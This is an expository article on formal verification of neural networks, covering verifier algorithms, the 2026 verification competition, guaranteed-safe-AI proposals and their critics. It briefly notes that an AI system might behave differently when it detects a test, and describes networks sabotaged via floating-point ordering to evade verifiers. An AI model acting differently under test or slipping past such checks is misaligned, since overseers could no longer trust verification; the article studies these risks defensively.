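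The proof therefore covers only digits that the generator can produce. It doesn't cover sevens that people slant in a way the generator never learned. The classifier also has to correctly label any unreadable digits the generator produces.

MetaRoom uses geometry instead of a learned generator. It computes what a robot's camera would see from slightly different positions in its detailed three-dimensional maps of indoor scenes. For a small movement, it records the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes, and the classifier must give the same label to every image within those limits. These images include every view along the movement, but also images that mix pixel values from different positions, so a counterexample may be an image that no camera position would produce.

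The movements are tiny, such as 0.00001 metres forward or back, or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Covering one metre of forward movement would take 50,000 such boxes end to end, and sideways movement or a change in lighting would need more boxes. A robot moves much further than a hundredth of a millimetre between pictures, so one of these proofs gives almost no information about how the classifier will do as the robot crosses a room.

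### Sentences as boxes

Text has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. safeNLP, a benchmark for text classifiers, therefore uses embeddings. One of its two classifiers recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, since European law requires chatbots to disclose this when asked. The other deals with medical questions, where a chatbot's advice could be harmful.

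For each sentence that a classifier should recognise, the designers generated versions with the same meaning by changing characters or words, or by having a language model rephrase it. They converted each version into an embedding of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained all the embeddings. The property is that the classifier recognises every point in the box.

The box only approximates the meaning. In two dimensions, if two versions of a sentence were at (0, 1) and (1, 0), the box would also include (0, 0) and (1, 1), which might represent quite different sentences or none at all. A box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, and nearly all of them will be far from any of the generated versions. A user may also phrase the question in a way that nobody generated, and its embedding may fall outside the box.

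Even with a perfect box, the verifier would check only a small network with one hidden layer of 128 units, which could screen messages before they reach a larger model. It wouldn't check the network that produced the embeddings or the chatbot's reply.

### Specifying harm in the world

All these properties concern a network's numerical inputs and outputs, sometimes with a description of motion added. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) calls checking such properties computational verification, which means proving that an output meets a stated condition, given certain inputs. Semantic verification would mean proving that the output is true of the world, for example that a diagnosis is correct. That would require a formal description of the world, and Koomullil doesn't attempt it.

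People often can't state in advance what they want an AI system to do. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) calls this the "specification problem". *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) argues that checking whether a specification is right for a machine acting in the physical world would require a complete physical model of that world.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to build the missing description. Their approach has three parts: a world model that predicts the consequences of an AI system's output, a specification of which consequences are acceptable, and a verifier. If *W* is the world model and ψ the condition for safety, the simplest version of the property is

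$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}: \ \psi\big(W(x, f(x))\big).$$

The condition now applies to the predicted outcome instead of the output *f*(*x*). Where a full proof isn't possible, the verifier could give an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that society will need such guarantees for powerful AI, because testers can miss serious failures and a system might behave differently when it detects a test.

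Harm is hard to define. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the user's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler definition may fail once a system optimises for it. For example, a chatbot could satisfy "no user reports harm" by discouraging people from reporting it.

*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson, argues that formal verification won't soon provide guarantees against the threats people worry about most. Dickson gives the example of the *Perseverance* Mars lander. Engineers proved that its software was free of certain internal faults but proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Eliminating every software failure would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

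Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing the knowledge required to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

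One commenter replied that Dickson had attacked an exaggerated version of the proposal. The reply is fair, because Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. But their examples also include a system that would judge whether any given genetic sequence is too dangerous to make. A developer could write the narrower property today by listing the forbidden sequences, but nobody can yet write an exact condition that identifies every dangerous sequence missing from the list.

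Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the objection that the world is too complex to model. Their best argument is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so outsiders can challenge them. But stating an assumption doesn't make it true. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) explain that when engineers use an older technique to check a simplified model of a system, the guarantee applies to the model and not to the original system.

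Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest including the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model's probability of being wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan it predicts to be safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of 0.1% per step, that is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Someone also has to establish the error probability, which is difficult for situations that have never happened.

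People's behaviour is especially hard to predict, so one proposal is for the world model to allow a set of possible human actions, all of which the verifier would have to consider. This has the same weakness as a box around an image. If the set is too small, it omits things that people do, and if it is too large, the verifier may find no useful plan that is safe.

In the comments on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argued that engineers should design systems from the start so that their safety can be proved. Omohundro focused on infrastructure, such as hardware that provably can't leak a secret key. Another commenter agreed that programmers can prove what their own program does, but doubted they could prove it harmless to everything else. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database,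 so the proof would have to describe that database and every other system the program might reach.

Omohundro also expected AI to become good at writing proofs by about 2026, and it has. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. But someone still has to define harm. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, observe that as proofs take less effort, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing what to model.

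World models have the same gap. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions aren't enough to make a world model safe, partly because errors in what it observes or remembers can lead to unsafe decisions. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes a world model that would block any output whose risk, defined as probability times severity, is above a certified level. It calls for society to define the measures of safety and to include long-term harm to institutions such as a free press, but nobody has a formula for that kind of harm.

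The largest practical attempt has also moved towards software. Dalrymple led a programme called Safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British government research agency. The programme aimed to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs, to give AI the kind of safety assurance people expect from nuclear power and passenger aircraft (ARIA, 2024). In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA announced that the programme would concentrate on a broader set of mathematical tools. The £18 million meant for training specialised AI systems would go to those tools instead (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*).

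ARIA still supports the original vision. It attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and to a lower chance that countries will soon agree to use a "gatekeeper" that checks each output of powerful AI systems before it takes effect. ARIA doesn't cite the difficulty of defining harm, but its new focus on cybersecurity largely avoids that problem, because programmers can define exactly what it means for a program to read memory it shouldn't.

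## Running a verifier

A developer gives a verifier the trained model, the property file and a time limit. The verifier returns a proof or a counterexample, or stops without an answer. Most verifiers calculate bounds on the network's output over the whole input region at once, and divide the problem into smaller pieces if those bounds are too loose.

### A network with two units

Most networks that verifiers handle consist largely of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This network has two of them:

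$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad -1 \le x_1 \le 1, \quad 0 \le x_2 \le 1.$$

Here *s* is the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *d* is the difference *x*₁ − *x*₂. At the input (0.5, 0.25), *s* is 0.75 and *d* is 0.25, so *f* is 0.5.

Suppose the developer wants to prove that *f* is at least −0.5 everywhere in the region. A person can see that this is true because *x*₂ is never negative, which means *s* is never smaller than *d* and *f* is never below 0. Nobody can spot such relationships in a network with thousands of units, so a verifier needs a procedure that doesn't depend on spotting them.

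### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, the procedure that needs the least computation, finds the lowest and highest value each unit can take, one layer at a time. Here *s* lies between −1 and 2, and *d* between −2 and 1. Replacing negative values with zero gives 0 to 2 for the first unit and 0 to 1 for the second. After the subtraction, *f* lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct, but they don't prove that *f* is at least −0.5.

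Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the general rule. If a layer computes *y* = *Wx* + *c* and its inputs lie between *l* and *u*, the outputs lie between

$$W^{+}l + W^{-}u + c \qquad\text{and}\qquad W^{+}u + W^{-}l + c,$$

where *W*⁺ contains only the positive weights and *W*⁻ only the negative ones. For the lowest output, the program combines each positive weight with the input's lowest value and each negative weight with its highest.

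The bound of −1 is too low because it treats the two units as independent. For *f* to reach −1, the first unit would have to output 0 while the second outputs 1. The second outputs 1 only at (1, 0), where the first also outputs 1.

This kind of error grows quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a verifier's calculations across two graphics processors (GPUs) to save memory, which forced them to use interval bounds for some hidden units. For a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, the final bounds matched those from a single GPU almost exactly. With four layers they were off by up to 5.6, and with six by up to 792. All the bounds were still valid, but bounds that wide rarely prove anything.

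### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of how the units depend on the same inputs. Instead of two numbers, it bounds each unit with two straight lines. If a unit's total *z* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, then

$$\lambda z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. If the total can't change sign, no approximation is necessary, because the unit outputs either *z* itself or zero.

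A lower bound on *f* needs a low estimate of the first unit and a high estimate of the second. For the second unit, *l* is −2 and *u* is 1, so its output is at most (*d* + 2)/3. Substituting both lines gives

$$f \;\ge\; \lambda s - \frac{d+2}{3} \;=\; \left(\lambda - \tfrac13\right)x_1 + \left(\lambda + \tfrac13\right)x_2 - \tfrac23 .$$

The right-hand side is a linear function of the original inputs, so its minimum is at a corner of the region and is easy to calculate. With a slope of 1 the minimum is −4/3, which is worse than the interval bound. With a slope of 0 it is −1. A slope of 1/3 cancels *x*₁ and gives −2/3, the best result any slope can give. A refinement called α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to search for a good slope for each unit.

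Even −2/3 is below −0.5, so the property remains unproved. Interval bounds, CROWN and α-CROWN are all sound, so they never prove a false property. But they aren't complete, because they can fail to determine whether a property holds, however long they run.

### Branch and bound

To get a definite answer, a verifier can split the problem into cases according to whether each unit's total is positive or negative. Within each case, every unit is either switched on or switched off, and the network is an ordinary linear function:

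| First unit | Second unit | *f* becomes | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On (*s* ≥ 0) | On (*d* ≥ 0) | *s* − *d* = 2*x*₂ | 0 |
| On (*s* ≥ 0) | Off (*d* ≤ 0) | *s* | 0 |
| Off (*s* ≤ 0) | On (*d* ≥ 0) | −*d* | 0 |
| Off (*s* ≤ 0) | Off (*d* ≤ 0) | 0 | 0 |

The minimum over the whole region is therefore 0, which proves that *f* is at least −0.5.

A verifier can often avoid checking every case. Suppose it splits only on the second unit. If that unit is off, *f* equals the first unit's output, which can't be negative. If it is on, *f* is ReLU(*s*) − *d*. Since ReLU(*s*) is at least *s*, *f* is at least *s* − *d*, which equals 2*x*₂. Both branches have a lower bound of 0, so the verifier can stop without splitting on the first unit. This method is called branch and bound. The verifier divides the problem, calculates bounds for each part, and divides again only the parts that remain undecided.

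The bounds in a branch must also account for the split. In the third row of the table, *f* equals *x*₂ − *x*₁, which falls to −1 at (1, 0), but that point is outside the branch because *s* is 1 there and the branch requires *s* to be at most 0. The β-CROWN method handles this by adding β*s* to the bound, where β is zero or positive. Since *s* is never positive inside the branch, the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the bound becomes *x*₂ − *x*₁ + *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 2*x*₂, whose minimum is 0. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, this lets a GPU evaluate thousands of branches in parallel without solving a separate optimisation problem for each.

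Alternatively, the verifier can divide the range of an input. If it cuts the region at *x*₁ = 0, the second unit is always off in the left half, so *f* is at least 0 there. In the right half, the first unit is always on, and linear bounds give a minimum of exactly −0.5, which is just enough. This works well for networks with a handful of inputs, but with thousands, cutting each range even once would produce far too many pieces.

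A verifier should also look for counterexamples, since one is enough to disprove the property and end the search. Verifiers usually find them by starting at a point in the region and moving in the direction that lowers the output fastest. To test the property "*f* is at least 0.5", a verifier could start at (0.6, 0.4), where *f* is 0.8, and reduce *x*₂, which lowers *f* fastest there. At (0.6, 0.2), *f* is 0.4, so the property is false.

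### Exact encodings

Developers can also write the whole question as a list of conditions and give it to a satisfiability solver, a general-purpose program that searches for values that meet all of them. For the worked network, the list contains the limits on the inputs, the definitions of *s* and *d*, the failure condition *f* < −0.5, and one either-or condition for each unit. The second unit's condition is that either *d* is at least 0 and its output is *d*, or *d* is at most 0 and its output is 0.

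The solver picks one side of an either-or condition and checks whether the remaining linear conditions can all hold. If the second unit is off, *f* equals the first unit's output, which would have to be below −0.5. That is impossible whether the first unit is on or off. Assuming the second unit is on also leads to contradictions, so no counterexample exists. A solver can record each conflict so that it never tries the same combination again, an approach the verifier NeuralSAT borrows from satisfiability solvers.

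Mixed-integer programming replaces each either-or condition with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. For a unit with total *z* between *l* and *u* and output *y*, the conditions are

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,\delta, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1-\delta).$$

If δ is 1, the second and fourth conditions force *y* to equal *z*. If δ is 0, the first and third force *y* to be 0. The solver then minimises *f* subject to all these conditions.

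If δ in this encoding can take any value between 0 and 1, the last two conditions combine into the same upper line that CROWN uses. Tighter limits *l* and *u* make that line more accurate, so a good bounding method also speeds up the exact solver. According to Ladner and colleagues, the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks, with limits that α-CROWN has already tightened.

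### Why some properties take too long

Reluplex, a solver that Guy Katz and colleagues introduced in a 2017 paper, handled ReLU units while searching for a solution to linear conditions. The same paper proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are easy to check, and no known method solves all such problems quickly.

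The proof translates 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT is the standard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "*x* or *y* or *z*". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(1 − *x* − *y* − *z*) outputs 1 if all three are false and 0 otherwise. For a condition that says "not *x*", the network uses 1 − *x* instead of *x*. The network has one such unit per condition, and their sum is the number of broken conditions, so an input that makes the sum 0 is a solution. A few more units can rule out values between 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

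In the worst case, the number of branches doubles with each extra unit. The 300 units of an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network can be on or off in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Yet the original checks of these networks took from seconds to days, though some never finished. By 2026, three verifiers could settle all 186 checks within about two minutes each. One of the three, PyRAT, proved each of the first 45 in under three seconds.

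The number of units matters less than the number whose sign is uncertain. If the region in the worked example were smaller, with *x*₁ between 0.5 and 1 and *x*₂ between 0 and 0.25, both units would always be on, and the verifier could show that *f* equals 2*x*₂ without splitting. Larger regions leave more units with an uncertain sign. A developer who can't get an answer for a large region may get one for a smaller region, but the proof will cover fewer inputs.

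Two models that behave identically can take very different amounts of time to verify, because the time also depends on how a network computes its answer. If the total *z* entering a ReLU unit is always between 1 and 3, the unit is always on. But *z* also equals 2 + ReLU(*z* − 2) − ReLU(2 − *z*), which uses two units that can each be on or off. A tool called ReluSplitter uses changes of this kind to make networks harder to verify without changing their outputs. The developer therefore can't tell from a model's behaviour how long a proof will take.

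### The 2026 competition

The best recent comparison of verifiers is the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues organised. Each test, or instance, consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran every tool on cloud computers of equal cost and usually allowed about six hours or less for each benchmark, a set of related instances. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and got no bonus for finishing before the time limit. The organisers then rescaled the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100.

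The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. These are the results for the four highest-ranked tools and for SuperSimple, which the competition's organisers included as a basic point of comparison:

| Tool | Instances solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
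| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN combines the methods above and has won every year since 2021. In the previous year's competition it finished ahead of NeuralSAT and five other tools, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck is new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it came within 2% of the winner's total.

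SuperSimple first searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if those fail. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. A developer who only wants to find failures can therefore get most of the benefit from a simple search. Branch and bound helps mainly when the property is true or the counterexamples are rare.

The winner solved 94% of the instances, but a developer shouldn't expect the same rate on their own model. Almost a third of the instances came from safeNLP, whose text classifiers have only about 4,000 parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training). The designers of some other benchmarks removed properties that CROWN could prove easily, or chose changes large enough to be challenging. The results for individual benchmarks are more informative:

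| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

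VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties let only one pixel value change, while others let all 150,528 change. When only one value changes, the possible inputs form a short line, and most of the network's units may keep the same sign along it. So the result shows that a verifier can process a network of this size, but not that it could prove robustness to larger changes across a whole photograph.

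The two vision transformers were harder to verify, even though they have less than a thousandth as many parameters. They classify small photographs using the kind of network behind current language models. The benchmark's designers limited them to two or three layers and replaced layer normalisation, a standard operation, with one that is easier to verify. The models classify only about 60% of the photographs correctly, and the test allowed each brightness value to change by at most one step out of 255.

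A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. This is weak evidence that it is better at them, because the benchmark's designers had already removed most images for which they could find a counterexample, so few false proofs would have been detected. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

On the traffic-sign networks, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, but no tool proved any property. These networks use only +1 and −1 for their weights and signals, and a unit that jumps between two values is hard to bound with straight lines.

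The lender's model would be much easier to verify than any of the image classifiers. A small ReLU network that reads ten attributes is closer in size to the ACAS Xu networks, so a verifier could probably prove or disprove the rule about approving high earners. The tools can also check monotonicity, the lender's other property. In a smaller track of the competition, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu networks. A network is unlikely to be monotonic unless its developer trained it to be.

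Memory is another limit. CROWN has to store the network's weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds, usually on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units, which needed about 27 gigabytes on one GPU. Splitting the calculation across two GPUs halved the memory needed on each. Their other approach splits only the stored weights. In tests on wide networks, it reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% without changing the bounds. But during branch and bound, the adjustable slopes used more memory than the weights, so splitting the weights doesn't solve the main memory problem for the hardest properties.

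### Networks trained to be easier to verify

Developers can train networks whose properties are easier to prove. Albarghouthi describes a theoretical result that for any network, there is another that behaves almost identically and can be verified with interval bounds. Building that network directly is likely to take exponential time, so developers use training to look for a similar one.

In certified training, the program calculates interval bounds around each training image and penalises the network if those bounds allow a wrong label. Used alone, this penalty tends to produce cautious networks with low accuracy. The method behind one of the 2026 benchmarks, MTL-IBP, therefore mixes it with a second penalty, for mistakes on images that a search has altered to fool the network:

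$$L = (1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \kappa\,L_{\text{interval}} .$$

The developer chooses κ, between 0 and 1. A higher value makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier also proves local robustness. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

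| Images and largest change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

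CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, and 2/255 means two brightness steps. Ordinarily trained networks classify well over 90% of these photographs correctly, so certified training reduces accuracy considerably.

For the first network in the table, 1,750 of the 10,000 images (17.5%) are classified correctly but not certified. For 1,092 of them, the verifier found a small change to the image that alters the network's answer. It ran out of time on the other 658, so those may or may not be robust. The share of images that are both classified correctly and robust is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6%.

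The same calculation changes the comparison with the wide network. Its certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but the verifier timed out on more than twice as many images and found failures on slightly fewer of the images the network classifies correctly (1,076). Its true robust accuracy could be from 60.3% to 74.6%. The wide network may be the more robust of the two, and a developer who chose by certified accuracy alone could reject it because the verifier was too slow. There is much less doubt at 8/255, where the verifier found counterexamples for all but 134 of the 2,170 images that the normal network classifies correctly but that were not certified.

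Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 (5%) timed out. These alone used almost five weeks of computing time without producing an answer. Developers who report certified accuracy should therefore also report the time limit and the number of timeouts.

### GPT-style models

Transformers are hard to verify partly because of attention, the step in which a model calculates how much weight to give each earlier token (a word or part of a word). This calculation multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and a straight line approximates such a product poorly. Ordinary interval bounds also ignore the requirement that the weights add up to 1.

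*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tokens whose weights sum to 1. The first token's weight is between 0.5 and 0.7, the second's between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third's between 0.2 and 0.4. Because the first weight is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, the second can be at most 0.3. The first token therefore always has the largest weight, by at least 0.2, whereas the intervals alone would allow the first two to tie at 0.5. The paper's method builds the sum constraint into the bounds and represents products with polynomials instead of straight lines.

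They applied it to GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They let every number in the embeddings of the input tokens change by up to 0.002 and tried to show that the model's most likely next token stayed the same. They succeeded in 45 of 50 cases when they compared that token only with the model's other leading candidates, 20 tokens in all. They succeeded in 20 of 50 when they compared it with the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, mainly because they used a much looser bound for the remaining tokens. Each case took about 18 seconds.

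The input region is too small to include a prompt with even one word replaced, since a change of 0.002 is about 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. Users also can't type a slightly shifted embedding. The result shows that changes this small don't alter the prediction, but it gives no assurance about how the model responds to a rephrased question.

The results for the whole model also fall short of a proof. The method approximates the network with a linear function and must allow for the approximation error. Zhang and colleagues call their results sound, but for the whole model they estimate this error from samples and then double it for safety. Samples can miss the worst case, so even the doubled estimate may be too low. Zhang and colleagues tried to break the certificates and found no counterexample in 450 checks across GPT-2 small and a smaller model. They also have a formula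 for a guaranteed limit on the error, but in a test on a small four-layer transformer, that limit was at least 75 times the sampled estimate. Using it would probably leave far fewer predictions certified.

The method already works less well on the next larger model, GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. The researchers tested only second-layer attention, using eight-token inputs and changes of up to 0.0005. They certified 41% of the attention patterns they checked, although a search for counterexamples found none for 91%. Each input took about 45 minutes.

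Long inputs cause a separate problem, because the cost of most methods grows with the number of tokens. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, avoid this with models such as Mamba, which carry a memory of fixed size from one token to the next. In the simplest case, each number *h* in the memory follows the rule

$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + u_t ,$$

where *a* is between 0 and 1 and *u* comes from the current token. If *a* is 0.9 and each token adds an uncertainty of at most 0.01, the total uncertainty in *h* can never exceed 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, however long the text is. The verifier does the same small amount of work for each token.

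Interval bounds can fail badly if the memory's numbers also mix with one another. In one example, each step rotates a pair of numbers and shrinks them by 15%. A rotated box doesn't fit inside an upright box of the same size, so the verifier has to use a larger one at every step. As a result, the bounds grow by 20% a step while the true values shrink. After 50 tokens, the box would be thousands of times wider than the range of values the memory can reach. Using disks instead of boxes avoids the problem in this case, because a disk keeps the same shape when rotated.

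Xie and Alanwar included these bounds in the training penalty for small models. On one task, models with a simple kind of memory called minGRU classified over 80% of documents correctly in every training run. They also kept nearly as many certificates when any number of altered copies of a passage came before the document. Mamba models trained the same way scored below 78% accuracy in two of three runs. The method can also cover every text made from a chosen set of tokens, but in their tests those bounds were useful mainly when the set contained a single token.

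## Judging a verifier's verdict

Suppose the lender runs a verifier on its rule about approving high earners. If the result is "proved", the rule holds for every applicant in the region, provided the verifier is correct and the deployed model calculates the same scores as the one the lender verified. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the lender can enter that applicant into the model and check whether the model rejects them. If the verifier stops without an answer or runs out of time, the lender still doesn't know whether the rule holds.

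An undecided result may reflect the verifier more than the model. One benchmark in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues organised had 80 properties of a small drone's controller. PyRAT found 8 counterexamples and left the other 72 undecided. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of those 72 and found counterexamples to the other 4. The lender can allow more time, try another verifier or divide the region into smaller ones. Until one of these gives a definite result, it should treat the rule as unproved rather than broken.

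Some tools also report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox tries many inputs, searches around those with the most extreme outputs, and reports success if the range of outputs it found doesn't break the property. Its developer calls these results high-confidence but unsound. On a benchmark of 21 properties for image generators, it gave 19 correct answers and 2 wrong ones.

### Bugs in the verifier

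A sound method can still produce false proofs if its implementation has a bug. Such bugs are hard to notice because a false proof looks like a valid one until someone finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proving every property in the vision-transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

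In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested verifiers on properties they knew to be false. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at a few chosen points and to resist attacks everywhere else. They kept the margin of error at those points small so that an ordinary search would miss them. They then attacked each network with thousands of search steps from 1,000 starting points and kept only the 206 counterexamples that the attacks failed to find. They also included properties with no planted counterexample, so a developer couldn't score well with a verifier that called every property false.

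Three established verifiers produced false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all ten false properties on two networks with average pooling, a layer that slides a small window across an image and outputs the average of each window. Both verifiers used a software library that calculated bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29 of 30 false properties on three other networks, for reasons that remain unclear.

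Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weaker evidence if they share code. PyRAT, which gave no false proofs in this test, would have been a better second verifier for the pooling networks. None of the verifiers gave a false proof on networks with only standard convolutional or fully connected layers and ReLU units, so a developer whose model uses less common layers has more reason to doubt a proof. That developer can test a verifier by training a small network with the same layers and planting counterexamples in it, as Zhou and colleagues did.

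Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable 3-SAT logic problems into ReLU networks, so 50 of the properties to be verified are known to be false and 50 are known to be true. In 2026, four tools got all 100 right, while SuperSimple got 14 wrong. Tests like these can reveal bugs but can't show that a verifier has none.

### Rounding in the deployed model

Most proofs describe a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers usually use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 because the computer rounds the first sum down to 16,777,216, while 64-bit numbers give the correct answer, 1. The order of operations also matters, since subtracting before adding 1 gives 1 in both cases.

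*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that rounding could invalidate a verifier's guarantees, but its attack needed the verifier and the deployed model to use different precision. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity considered verifiers that correctly bound a network's exact, real-number output, and asked whether those bounds also cover every output a real computer might produce. They showed that a different order of additions can be enough to invalidate the guarantees.

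Researchers took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a unit whose output depends on how the computer adds a list of constants. One output left the network's answers unchanged, and another made them wrong. One modified network was 98.11% accurate with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another was 0.11% accurate when a graphics processor handled one image at a time and 98.11% when it handled ten, because the batch size changed the order of the additions.

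The hardest version adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number and subtracts it. In that order the result is 512. If the huge number is added before the ones and subtracted after them, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. Interval bounds calculated in the written order stay close to 512 and exclude 0. To be safe, a verifier would have to cover every order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst one is NP-hard.

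The researchers ran eight verifiers on 100 images for each network. All eight missed the behaviour that depended on precision and the hardest version of the order-dependent behaviour. Four also missed an easier version. None of the eight computing environments the researchers tried triggered the hardest version, but the verifiers could not rule it out.

Somebody had sabotaged these networks, so the result matters most to a lender that buys its model from an outside supplier. In an honestly trained model, rounding usually changes a score only slightly. It can still change a decision near the threshold, and Szász and colleagues cite other work that made networks give wrong answers just by reordering their calculations. The lender can leave a margin for rounding by proving that every qualifying applicant scores at least 0.51 when the threshold is 0.5. But this guarantees the decision only if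 someone has also shown that rounding can never change a score by more than 0.01.

### What counted as an error in 2026

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that missed the stated conditions by a small amount, which amounts to checking a different rule. If the lender's rule covers incomes of at least $60,000, a rejected applicant who earns $59,999.99 doesn't break it. Under the old approach, one tool could prove the rule, another could return that applicant as a counterexample, and both answers could count as correct.

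In 2026, the organisers required the input to lie exactly inside the region. They ran the network on that input using a fixed software version on a CPU. If the output clearly broke the property, the counterexample counted and any tool that had "proved" the property lost points. If the output came within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool that reported the counterexample still got full points, but its answer couldn't be used against a rival's proof. For the lender, a score of 0.50005 would fall into this second group. The organisers acknowledge that their run also involves rounding, so another computer might give a different answer in the closest cases.

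The table shows how many wrong results, or missing counterexamples, they recorded for some of the tools in the main track.

| Tool | Correct answers | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
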